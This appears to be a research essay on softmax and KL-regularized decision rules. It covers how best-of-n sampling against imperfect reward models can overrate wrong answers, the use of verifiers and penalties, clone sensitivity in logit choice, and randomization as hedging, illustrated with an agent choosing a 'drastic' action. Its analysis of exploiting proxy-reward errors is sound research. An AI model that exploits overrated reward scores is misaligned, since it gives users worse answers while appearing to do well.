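On the information-cost reading, more compute removes the agent's caution, and the agent loses nothing because the drastic action's utility really is 3. However, Ortega and colleagues assume that a single beta can summarize every limit on deliberation. A faster processor won't raise beta much if the bottleneck is memory.

A faster processor lets the agent find more actions with high estimated utilities, but doesn't make those estimates more reliable. If beta reflects ambiguity aversion, it should therefore rise only when the agent gets evidence about the utilities.

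A developer can also fix 1/beta as a coefficient in a training objective. More compute then brings the trained policy closer to the softmax policy for that coefficient, without changing the information-processing cost or anyone's trust in the reward. Rejection sampling is similar if beta is fixed. An agent with beta at 1 stops after about 15 draws on average, even if it has enough compute for a thousand.

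### More samples, imperfect scores

If scores were always right, more samples could never make best-of-n worse. Suppose instead that the drastic action's true utility is −2 but the agent still scores it at 3. The average true utility of best-of-n first rises, from 0.07 at n = 1 to 0.38 at n = 13, because more draws make the agent more likely to find an ambitious action and take it over a routine one. It then falls, becoming negative at n = 40 and reaching −0.90 at n = 100. But the average score keeps rising over the same range, from 0.12 to 2.27.

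Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move in one direction throughout. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they describe the rise and fall as inevitable. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple regression model in which more samples always help if the judge's reward is close enough to the truth. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the outcome depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the highest scores. If correct answers dominate, best-of-n can keep improving even when scores are heavy-tailed.

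To test this with language models, Khalaf and colleagues followed a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used in 2022. One reward model stands in for the true reward, and smaller models learn to imitate it from its preferences between pairs of answers. The experimenters can then see both the score used to select answers and the "true" quality of the answers selected.

Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model to each of 800 prompts. They trained imitation reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others, selecting answers by the imitation reward lowered true reward from the start, so the best policy was the default.

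Choosing the best n requires some true scores. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of them to find the point where true reward peaks. This supports the ambiguity reading as advice to a designer, because how far to move from the default depends on how the proxy scores compare with the true ones, and the designer can't learn that by drawing more samples.

Huang and colleagues make a similar point with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part is the reward model's typical error times the square root of n, because more draws also create more chances to pick an overrated answer. They argue that best-of-n goes wrong because n sets both the amount of computing and the degree of trust in the reward model.

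The alternative uses rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty instead of KL, and the strength of the penalty doesn't depend on the number of draws. Once the system has enough draws to approximate the penalized policy, further draws don't weaken the guarantee.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, harder competition problems and multiple-choice questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question. On the school mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, best-of-n with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With a better, 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%, so the extra caution was no longer needed, at least up to 8,192 samples. The comparison gives the alternative an advantage, because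 they tuned its penalty but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Many of the differences were also too small to be statistically significant.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied the penalty to individual answers instead of the whole policy. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers to GSM8K questions. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the network's prediction error from the answer's score. They then ran best-of-n on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, with n up to 512. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

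| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage from extra samples on all three benchmarks. But on the two harder ones, the system did best when it picked the most typical-looking answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues describe their method as pessimism about uncertain rewards, yet much of the benefit seems to come from selecting typical-looking answers. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

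These results also show that the KL divergence is a poor measure of safety here. If answers rarely repeat, picking the best of 512 answers by any score moves the policy about 5.2 nats from the default. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy at that distance was 1.7% with one score and 22.1% with another.

### Spending compute on evidence

Even if only evidence should remove caution, compute still matters because an agent can use it to gather evidence. The agent might simulate the drastic action, test a program it has written, or look up the facts behind an answer.

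In Bayesian updating, beta is an amount of evidence. Gottwald and Braun (2019) show that Bayes' rule has the softmax form, with beta equal to the number of observations. The options are hypotheses, the default is the prior belief, and the utility of a hypothesis is the average log-probability it gives to each observation. Ten new observations raise beta by ten, but rereading the old ones should leave it unchanged, however much computing that takes.

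Some recent systems do score higher with more compute. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system for answering questions that require a long web search. The system breaks each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each part. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16, while methods that gave each candidate a single overall score levelled off or improved slowly.

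A stronger checker also makes additional samples more useful. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 with a 0.6-billion-parameter checker was 59.8%, 63.2% and 62.2% at 32, 64 and 128 samples. With a 4-billion-parameter checker it was 73.8%, 76.2% and 79.0%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and their results in best-of-16 sampling. The comparison used only 16 samples, so it doesn't show which reward models would keep improving results with thousands.

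A checker's mistakes also limit how much extra samples help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for systems that pick at random among the answers a checker accepts. As the number of samples grows, the chance of submitting a correct answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a model is right 10% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, that share is only 50%, however many samples the model draws. An 8-billion-parameter model given many attempts at a set of mathematics problems produced at least one correct answer for 98% of them, but majority voting selected the correct answer for only about 43%.

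Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges makes the accepted answers less reliable if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

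The same limit applies to the three-action agent. On the ambiguity reading, halving the typical error in the utility estimates justifies doubling beta. If checks of the utilities have independent errors, averaging four checks instead of relying on one halves the error. Beta can then rise from 1 to 2, which raises the probability of the drastic action from 15% to 72%. If the errors of any two checks have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of checks reduces the typical error by only 29%. Beta can then rise only to about 1.41, which raises the probability to 35%. If every check has the same error, more checks justify no increase in beta.

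These figures assume that the checks confirm the estimate of 3. If the checks instead showed that the drastic action is worth −10, the agent would take it less often than under its default. Evidence can therefore make an agent more or less bold, while more draws scored by the same estimates can only make it bolder.

### A coefficient fixed in training

In soft best-of-n, compute can grow while the coefficient stays fixed. The system draws n candidates and chooses among them by a softmax rule with a fixed beta, whereas ordinary best-of-n always keeps the best one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches the softmax policy as n grows, with a KL gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the three-action example with beta at 1, the probability of the drastic action is 6.4% with 10 candidates, 13.3% with 100 and 14.8% with 1,000, and it never passes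 14.9%. With 1,000 candidates, ordinary best-of-n takes the drastic action almost every time.

More compute makes this agent bolder at first, because a small sample often doesn't include the drastic action. Similarly, a policy that starts at the default and stops training early may be more restrained than its coefficient implies, and longer training would remove that extra restraint. But once the policy reaches the optimum, more compute doesn't change it.

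A fixed coefficient protects against wrong scores only if someone chose it well. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward decline as the score rose among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, and left the scores accurate everywhere else. With the best choice of beta, soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50, but finding that beta, like finding the best n, required knowing the true rewards.

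The protection can also disappear after training. Suppose a developer trains the three-action agent to its optimum with beta at 1, so that it takes the drastic action 15% of the time. If the deployed system then draws ten actions from the trained policy and keeps the best, it takes the drastic action 80% of the time. It would need about 160 draws from the original default to reach that rate. Soft best-of-n also weakens the protection, because the betas add. Selecting among many candidates with beta at 1, from a policy already trained with beta at 1, gives the softmax policy for beta at 2, which takes the drastic action 72% of the time.

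## Two buses and a train: dividing an option into copies

An agent's choices can change when someone lists its options differently, even if its stakes, evidence and computing power stay the same. Suppose a commuter likes the train and the blue bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route and timetable. She doesn't care about color, so we would expect her to keep taking the train half the time and split the other half between the buses. Plain logit, which is softmax with a uniform default, instead gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so adding a bus that differs only in color reduces the train's share of her trips from one half to one third.

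### The independence property

Under plain logit, the odds of choosing x rather than y are

p(x) / p(y) = exp( beta (U(x) − U(y)) )

No other option appears in this formula, so adding or removing one leaves the odds unchanged. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and R. Duncan Luce derived the logit rule from it in 1959. In the example, the odds of train against blue bus must remain 1:1 when the red bus is added. The odds of red bus against blue bus are also 1:1, so each option has a probability of one third.

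Luce's own axiom is equivalent to the previous condition, though it looks less objectionable. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains, the axiom requires the probability of choosing an option from a menu to equal the probability of first choosing some smaller set that contains the option, times the probability of then choosing the option from that set.

Gerard Debreu objected to independence in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using records instead of buses. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote the example in full in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*. A listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five. If an equally good recording of the symphony by another conductor is added, independence implies that the listener chooses Debussy only three times in seven. The listener would then choose Beethoven more often than not, despite preferring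 Debussy to either recording of the symphony.

The usual fix is to model the choice in stages. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes a nested model in which the traveler first chooses between car and bus and then picks a particular bus. This works only if the modeler already knows which options belong together. Kruis and colleagues get the intuitive answer from a model that has a negative link between the two Beethoven recordings and eliminates options until one remains. If the process keeps running after that, Debussy's share falls to three sevenths, so in their model longer deliberation makes the copy matter more. But they chose the links to produce the expected answer and don't offer them as a theory of how people choose records.

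### Relisting the three actions

The same thing happens in the three-action example. The table gives the probability of the drastic action with beta at 1.

| Actions on the list | Uniform default over the list | Default of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, divided among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each action once | 0.844 | 0.149 |
| Routine action as ten variants | 0.612 | 0.149 |
| Drastic action twice | 0.915 | 0.149 |

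With the uniform default, ten routine variants with utility 0 add 10 to the softmax sum. When beta is 1, a single routine action would need a utility of log 10, or about 2.3, to add as much. In general, n copies have the same effect as adding (1/beta) log n to an action's utility, so copies matter most when the penalty is strong and beta is small. With beta at 0.1, the ten variants lower the probability of the drastic action from 0.39 to 0.11, while with beta at 5 it stays above 0.999. If an agent seems cautious because of a strong entropy bonus, much of that caution may come from how its actions were listed.

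The right-hand column stays constant only because the copies split the original default probability. Adding a second drastic action with its own default probability of 0.01 and rescaling the rest would raise the total probability of acting drastically from 15% to 26%.

In their 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun show that any default whose probabilities are fractions is equivalent to a uniform default over a longer list. They represent a default of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 with one, three and two equally likely copies. Similarly, the default of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 becomes a list of 100 entries: 90 routine, nine ambitious and one drastic. A uniform default over that list gives the drastic action the same 15% as before.

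### Choosing in stages

The additivity of the KL divergence, which lets an agent decide in stages without changing its total penalty, has a general form called the chain rule. Sort the actions into groups, and write p(g) for the probability that the agent chooses something from group g. Then

KL(p, p0) = sum over g of p(g) log( p(g) / p0(g) ) + sum over g of p(g) × KL within g

where the last KL divergence compares the agent's choices inside the group with the default's. To choose a group well, the agent needs to know what each one is worth. That value is the certainty-equivalent of choosing within the group:

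V(g) = (1/beta) log( average of exp(beta U(x)) over the default's choices within g )

Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out that this value replaces utility in the earlier decision. In the two-stage version of the three-action example, the group containing the ambitious and drastic actions has a value of log(0.9e + 0.1e³), or 1.49. With a default probability of 0.10 for the group, a softmax choice between it and the routine action gives the group a probability of 33%, the same as before.

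If a group contains only copies of one action, exp(beta U(x)) is the same for all of them, so V(g) equals U however many copies there are. The first decision doesn't change as long as the group's default probability stays the same. An entropy bonus lacks this property because it gives a group of n copies a value of U + (1/beta) log n.

### A default that the agent works out for itself

So far someone else has supplied the default. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study an agent that derives its own. Like the investor in the model of Hansen, Miao and Xing, it incurs a cost for learning about the state s before it acts, but it trusts its prior. Its choices follow the same rule as hers, a generalized logit with p(x|s) proportional to q(x) exp(beta U(x,s)), where the default q(x) is the overall frequency of action x. The agent chooses these frequencies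 too, and Matějka and McKay prove that the best ones maximize

average over s of (1/beta) log( sum over x of q(x) exp(beta U(x,s)) )

with the average taken under the prior. The default therefore depends on what the agent believed before it learned anything, and on the price of information.

The red bus makes no difference if the agent knows that the two buses have the same utility in every state. The sum then contains q(red) + q(blue), multiplied by a single exponential. Only the total matters, so the best total is the same as with one bus. The model doesn't determine how the agent divides that total between the colors.

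For example, suppose one of the three actions is worth 3, the other two are worth nothing, and the agent doesn't know which one is valuable. If beta is 1 and the prior chances that the valuable action is the routine, ambitious or drastic one are 82%, 12% and 5%, the agent does best to take these actions about 90%, 9% and 1% of the time overall. When the drastic action is the valuable one, the agent takes it 17% of the time. Listing the routine action as ten variants changes none of these figures. The example depends on the agent's uncertainty, because an agent that already knew its utilities were 0, 1 and 3 would have nothing to learn and would always take the drastic action.

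The agent also has to know which items are copies. Matějka and McKay show that if all the options look alike beforehand, q is uniform and the model reduces to plain logit. If the agent can't tell 12 items apart beforehand, and ten turn out to be worth 0, one worth 1 and one worth 3, it chooses the best item with probability 0.612, as in the table. The model therefore predicts full sensitivity to copies or none, depending on what the agent knew at the start.

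Their version of the bus problem covers the cases in between. The train has a sure payoff of 1/2. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0, and their speeds may be correlated. With beta at 2.5, solving the model gives these results:

- If the buses always run at the same speed, the commuter takes one of them half the time.
- If their speeds are unrelated, she takes a bus 85% of the time, compared with 75% if information had no cost. She saves attention by comparing the buses with each other more than with the train.
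- If the correlation is below about −0.31, she never takes the train, even though both buses may be slow.

Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose the first option pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the second always pays 1/2, and state 1 has a 70% probability. With beta at 1, the agent learns nothing and always takes the second option. If we add a third option that pays 3 in state 1 and loses 3 in state 2, the state becomes worth investigating. The agent then takes the third option 70% of the time and the first, which it never took before, 30% of the time. Softmax with a fixed default can't produce this increase, because a new option only adds to the sum in the denominator.

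Independence still holds within a single problem. Once the agent has settled on q, the odds of drastic against ambitious don't depend on the routine action's realized payoff. They can change only when the menu or the agent's prior does. In a simulation in *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), inattentive travelers chose among car, train and air. When the train gained 8.7 percentage points, the log odds of car against air changed by 0.07 on average, whereas two ordinary logit models predicted no change. The simulated travelers followed the rational inattention model by construction, so the result shows the size of the effect in that model but doesn't show that real travelers behave this way.

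### Do copies separate the two readings?

Matějka and McKay's result might suggest that an agent with information costs ignores copies and an ambiguity-averse one does not. Listing copies does affect an adversary that treats every listed item alike. With a uniform default and beta at 1, listing the routine action as ten variants lowers the drastic action's default probability from 1/3 to 1/12, and the adversary's penalty for any given reduction in that action's value also falls by a factor of four. The agent becomes more pessimistic about the drastic action without learning anything about it. The adversary now subtracts 1.99 from the action's value instead of 0.93, and the agent's guaranteed average drops from 2.07 to 1.01.

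But an agent with information costs is just as sensitive if its default is uniform over the list. This can be reasonable for an agent that searches by drawing items at random, since ten routine variants make the search longer. Under rejection sampling with beta at 1, they raise the average number of draws from 2.5 to 7.3.

Engh (2026), in *Inattention to States and Characteristics*, builds this difficulty into rational inattention. His example is a household choosing health insurance. It doesn't know how much care it will need, and it also has trouble telling which contracts offer high coverage. Learning about either one takes attention. Its choices follow a logit rule with weights

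f(x)^a × q(x)^(1−a)

where f(x) is the share of contracts of type x on the market, q(x) is the household's own overall frequency, and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a at 0, the household can identify contracts without effort and the model reduces to Matějka and McKay's. With a at 1, the market shares are the whole default, so adding more bad contracts makes the household more likely to buy one. At any value in between, the household sometimes buys every type on the market, including types that are never the best choice.

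An agent who doubts her prior need not be sensitive to copies either. In the model of Hansen, Miao and Xing, the investor distrusts her prior but still chooses her own overall frequencies, so known duplicates affect her problem only through their total frequency, however little she trusts the prior. Nature's penalty also satisfies the chain rule, so splitting "the project fails" into two kinds of failure changes nothing if their baseline probabilities sum to the original probability.

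A test with copies therefore shows whether the default comes from a count of items, a fixed policy or the agent's own calculation, but not why the agent stays near it. A supporter of the ambiguity reading could say that the adversary should treat two copies as one action, because any error in the utility of one is an error in the other. An information-cost theorist could similarly say that an agent shouldn't have to evaluate the same action twice. Both would be using knowledge about similarity that the KL formula doesn't contain.

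### Redundant actions and continuous controls

Copies are common in reinforcement learning because different actions often have the same effect. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example in which two of three actions lead to the same place. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions goes there two thirds of the time, as in the bus puzzle. This is a poor way to explore, since the agent visits some places more often only because more actions lead to them.

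They replace the entropy of actions with the entropy of the situations that follow. When actions have certain results, the usual bonus for an action, −log p(x), becomes

−log( p(x) + total probability of the other actions with the same result )

This merges redundant actions. In the three-action example with a uniform default, it would raise the probability of the drastic action from 0.612 back to 0.844. Baram and colleagues identify redundant actions by training a model to estimate which actions could have led from the situation before a step to the situation after it. One of their tests used a four-room grid with the start at the bottom right, the goal at the top left and several identical "right" actions, so an ordinary entropy bonus pulled the agent away from the goal. They report that their method helped there and in standard video-game and simulated-robot tasks.

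Continuous actions raise the same problem without any duplicates. Suppose a vehicle's speed is the square of its throttle setting, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with an entropy bonus and no preference about speed spreads its choices evenly over whatever variable it controls. It drives at less than a quarter of top speed half the time if it sets the throttle, but only a quarter of the time if it sets the speed directly. A KL penalty avoids this, provided the designer states the default distribution once and converts it correctly when changing variables.

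A robot can also go wrong by assuming that people choose in this way. *LESS is More* (2020) considers a robot that uses a softmax rule to predict which path a person will take. If one path goes left and an equally good one goes right, the robot gives the left path a probability of 0.5. Adding two more equally good paths close to the right-hand one lowers this to 0.25. The paper proposes an alternative rule that corrects for similarity between paths. In tests with a robot arm, this rule made the robot's inferences about people's preferences more robust.

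### Paraphrases and cloned answers

A language model can usually express one answer in many ways. Under a KL penalty, the answer's default probability is the sum of the default probabilities of its wordings. If the reward model gives every wording the same score, then by the chain rule the number of wordings makes no difference. An entropy bonus over whole responses would favor answers with more wordings, and having ten times as many would have the same effect as an extra 2.3/beta in reward.

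Real reward models may score paraphrases differently, and then the KL penalty doesn't fully protect against copies. Suppose the drastic action is an answer with two equally likely wordings, which the reward model scores at 2 and 4. The average is still 3, but the value of the pair is log((e² + e⁴)/2), or 3.43, because the policy shifts towards the higher-scoring wording. With the original default and beta at 1, the probability of the drastic answer rises from 15% to 21%. If the two wordings mean the same thing, the gap between their scores is a sign that the reward model is unreliable. The softmax agent chooses the drastic answer more often because of this gap, when a pessimistic agent should become more careful.

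Copies can also distort the reward itself. Developers often train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-duplicates, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. When annotators have different tastes, the method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, so duplicating an answer gives it more weight in the other answers' averages.

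Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, are evenly split between A and C, and prefer B to C 75% of the time. The average win rates are 55% for A and 57.5% for B, so B gets the higher reward. If we add a copy of A that ties with the original and beats B 60% of the time, the averages become 53.3% for A and 51.7% for B. A now gets the higher reward, even though the annotators' opinions of A and B haven't changed.

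Procaccia and colleagues' solution gives less weight to answers that resemble others. An answer's weight is the fraction of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so a new copy mostly takes its weight from the original. They prove that this makes the learned rewards robust to near-duplicates, assuming that annotators value similar answers similarly.

To illustrate the problem, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art ranked first after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted method, the near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators,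 and the researchers don't claim to know how common near-duplicates are in real preference data.

Their weights also depend on how they define the space of all possible answers. In the main experiment, they used a cube in the space of numerical vectors that represent the texts, and other choices gave similar results. A developer who uses this method no longer has to count the answers in a dataset, but still has to decide how to measure the distance between them.

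## Coin flips: randomizing to hedge or from lack of attention

The softmax agent in the three-action example takes the drastic action 15% of the time. On the information-cost reading, the agent randomizes because it hasn't finished deliberating, and it would be better off without the randomness. On the ambiguity reading, it randomizes on purpose, because an adversary that can't predict its action can do less harm, though whether this helps depends on what the adversary knows when it moves.

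### A coin and an unknown state

Suppose bet A pays 1 in state 1, bet B pays 1 in state 2, and the agent knows nothing about the odds. If it judges by the worst case, each bet is worth 0. It could also flip a fair coin to choose between them:

| Coin | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, take A | 1 | 0 |
| Tails, take B | 0 | 1 |

If Nature picks the state before the coin lands, the agent wins half the time in either state, so the coin guarantees an average of one half. If Nature picks the state afterwards, it can always choose the one in which the agent loses, so the coin guarantees nothing. The gap is smaller if Nature incurs a penalty for distorting the odds. With multiplier preferences, baseline odds of 50-50 and theta equal to 1, each bet is worth 0.38, while the coin flip is worth 0.5 if Nature moves first and 0.38 if it moves second.

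Howard Raiffa pointed out the value of such a coin in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Someone who dislikes betting on the box with the unknown mix of balls can let a coin choose the colour, and then has an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Monet and Vergopoulos explain in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) that many later theorists define ambiguity aversion as a liking for this kind of mixing, and that the standard framework assumes the unknown state resolves before the coin does.

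Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed in 1996 that the preference for mixing depends on the framework and can disappear when the model treats the coin as another part of the uncertain state. Kota Saito's 2015 model allows for both orders by taking a weighted average of the two values. With equal weights, the coin flip above is worth 0.25. In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's model, Nature instead picks a range of odds before the coin lands and exact odds from that range afterwards. If the possible ranges for the chance of state 1 are 0 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, each bet alone is still worth 0, but the coin flip is worth 0.2.

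Monet and Vergopoulos study the case where the coin resolves before the urn. They consider a ticket that pays $10 for heads and a red ball, or for tails and a black one. We can describe this ticket as using the coin to choose between two bets on the urn, which should appeal to someone who dislikes ambiguity, or as using the urn to choose between two bets on the coin, which should put them off. The ticket is as good as a bet on the coin in the standard framework, but as bad as a bet on the urn in theirs. They consider both orders equally plausible in general.

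For a real urn, Raiffa's argument seems right. If the coin is fair and independent of the urn, the chance of winning is one half in either order. The order matters when an opponent can react to the coin, or when the agent reconsiders after the coin has landed. An agent that sees heads holds bet A, with a worst case of 0, and would like to flip again, so it has to commit to the result to benefit from the coin.

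Ambiguity can also make choices random without hedging. In Lu (2021), *Random ambiguity*, an agent's set of plausible beliefs varies from one decision to the next, so a manager might hire an applicant one day and reject a similar one on another day, when she is warier. Lu's agent has no reason to randomize deliberately, because she sees no benefit in flipping a coin before the state is known.

### When the adversary sees the action

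The order of moves also determines whether softmax is a good defense. In Ortega and Lee's game, the adversary sees the agent's policy but sets its charges before the agent draws an action. Suppose it could wait for the draw. It would then charge the drawn action as much as if the agent always took that action, which is −(1/beta) log p0(x). The agent's average payoff after the charge would be

E_p[U] − (1/beta) KL(p, p0) − (1/beta) × entropy of p

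The last term, the extra harm that the adversary can do by waiting, cancels the benefit of being unpredictable. With beta at 1, the routine, ambitious and drastic actions are worth −0.11, −1.41 and −1.61 against this adversary, and a mixture is worth only the weighted average of its actions' values. The agent therefore does best by always taking the routine action. The softmax policy, worth 0.297 against the original adversary, would be worth −0.57 against this one.

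### People who change their answers

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomize on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. One lottery was clearly better in some questions, but not in the hard ones. For example, one hard question offered either a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, or an even chance of 16 or 94. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round, at 20 tokens to the dollar, so students couldn't build a portfolio by choosing different lotteries in different rounds.

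When the repetitions of a question were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the students gave inconsistent answers to at least one question. When students knew they would get the same question three times in a row, 71% still did. In one round for each question, students could also pay a token, worth five cents, to have the computer flip a coin to choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once.

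Changes of mind don't explain the switching well. Students spent a median of seven seconds on a hard question the first time it appeared in the announced series and two seconds on each repeat, about the time needed to move the mouse. Two independent coders read the answers to a questionnaire given afterwards and classified 79% of the students who had switched when a question was repeated in a row as having done so deliberately. Most of these students mentioned hedging or diversification. Another 12% said they had changed their minds.

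The results are hard to reconcile with softmax on either reading. In one question, the better lottery was never worse than the other and paid half a token more on average. At most 6% of students switched on it, compared with at least 39% on each hard question, where the gap in average payoff was as large as 7.25 tokens. If all students followed a softmax rule on average payoffs with a uniform default, a beta that made 39% of them switch at a gap of 7.25 tokens would make about 75% switch at a gap of half a token. Higher stakes didn't reduce the switching. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at Caltech one of the hard questions for ten times as much money, half of them switched, compared with 45% on that question in the main experiment.

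The experiment also doesn't show hedging against an unknown state, because the students knew the odds of every lottery. But they may have been unsure of their own tastes, and Fudenberg and colleagues cite the results as consistent with their model of an agent with that uncertainty.

Other explanations are possible. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that tastes and information stay fixed between consecutive repeats, and they acknowledge that a model with fresh taste shocks for each repeat would also fit. Announcing three identical questions may have suggested to students that they should vary their answers. Some students probably bought the coin by mistake, since 4% paid for it even when one lottery was never worse than the other. And 23% of the students switched only when the repeats were far apart, as models of changing tastes or error predict.

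### Applicants who contradict themselves

In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) found similar behavior with shopping vouchers. In one classroom experiment, 69 students chose twice between a package of Starbucks and Amazon vouchers worth 24 euros and a Starbucks voucher worth 19 euros. If a student won a prize, the first choice had a 60% chance of counting and the second had a 40% chance. The two choices differed for 28% of students. In a separate group that chose only once, 81% took the package, compared with 64% in the first group's second choice. Independent errors in each choice would have made these shares about equal.

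In another experiment, 53% of students chose an explicit lottery between two vouchers. But two of the four options on the form were lotteries, so students who ticked a box at random would have chosen a lottery half the time.

The largest body of evidence comes from German university admissions. For subjects such as medicine and psychology, a central clearinghouse asked applicants to rank universities separately for several admission procedures, which it then ran one after another. Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64% submitted different lists for two of these procedures. Many had good strategic reasons, so Dwenger and colleagues excluded applicants who could gain from misreporting their preferences and those for whom one of the lists was unlikely to matter. Of the remaining 8,508, 14% still submitted different lists. The researchers estimate that at least a fifth of these applicants ended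 up at a university they liked less than one they could have attended. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (2018), adds a survey of applicants that supports the view that they randomized intentionally.

Dwenger and colleagues attribute this to responsibility aversion. A person who chooses A and finds herself in state 2 knows that B would have been better, and blames herself. If she had let a coin decide, she could blame the coin instead. This motive doesn't depend on when Nature moves, and the coin doesn't have to improve her worst case. The experiments are therefore good evidence that some people randomize on purpose, but weaker evidence that they do so to defend themselves against an adversary.

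### Options that insure each other

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) gives a general model of deliberate randomization. The agent considers every mixture of the available options and picks the one whose final distribution of prizes it likes best. Apart from ties, it randomizes only when it prefers some mixture to each of the options in that mixture.

In one version of the model, the agent is unsure which of several utility functions to use. It finds the sure amount that is worth as much as a lottery under each function, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. If one lottery does badly under one function and a second does badly under another, a mixture of the two can be acceptable under both. This caution doesn't reduce the value of a sure amount, so the agent also has the special liking for certainty that Maurice Allais described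 in 1953. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students who showed that pattern were somewhat more likely to switch answers when the same question was repeated in a row, with a correlation of 0.22.

When an agent hedges this way, removing one option can make another less likely to be chosen, which cannot happen under softmax. Suppose the two-state bet also has an option C that pays 0.4 in either state, and Nature moves before the coin lands. The agent flips a coin between A and B, for an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state. If B is removed, the agent can no longer hedge A, and putting any probability on A lowers the worst-case expected payoff below 0.4. The agent then always takes C, so the probability of A falls from one half to zero.

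Under softmax with a fixed default, removing an option can only make the others more likely, a property economists call regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent in their model who randomizes for any reason other than indifference must violate regularity in some choice. Softmax therefore can't represent this kind of hedging, even though softmax is the best defense against the reward adversary. Randomizing against that adversary spreads the agent's exposure, but the actions don't insure each other as A and B do, because the adversary can lower each action's payoff separately.

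The inattentive agent of Matějka and McKay can also violate regularity, because a new option can make the state worth investigating. A violation therefore doesn't prove that the agent is hedging. But if the agent cannot learn about the state before choosing, only hedging would produce a violation.

### Offers the agent might refuse

Another way to find out why an agent randomizes is to offer it a device that draws an action from its softmax policy with no effort on its part. With beta at 1, an agent with information costs would pay up to 0.333 for the device, the deliberation cost that it saves. An agent that hedges would pay nothing if it could already randomize. If it couldn't, its best fixed choice would be the routine action, worth −0.11, and it would pay up to 0.40. Willingness to pay for the device is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent can already randomize.

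A more informative test is to offer each agent a free service that always replaces its choice with the action that has the highest estimated utility. The agent with information costs should accept, because it would get 3 instead of 0.297. The hedging agent should refuse, because always taking the drastic action is worth −1.6 against its adversary. But the hedging agent has a reason to refuse only if it knows about the service before the adversary sets its charges. If the offer comes as a surprise afterward, all three actions are worth 0.297.

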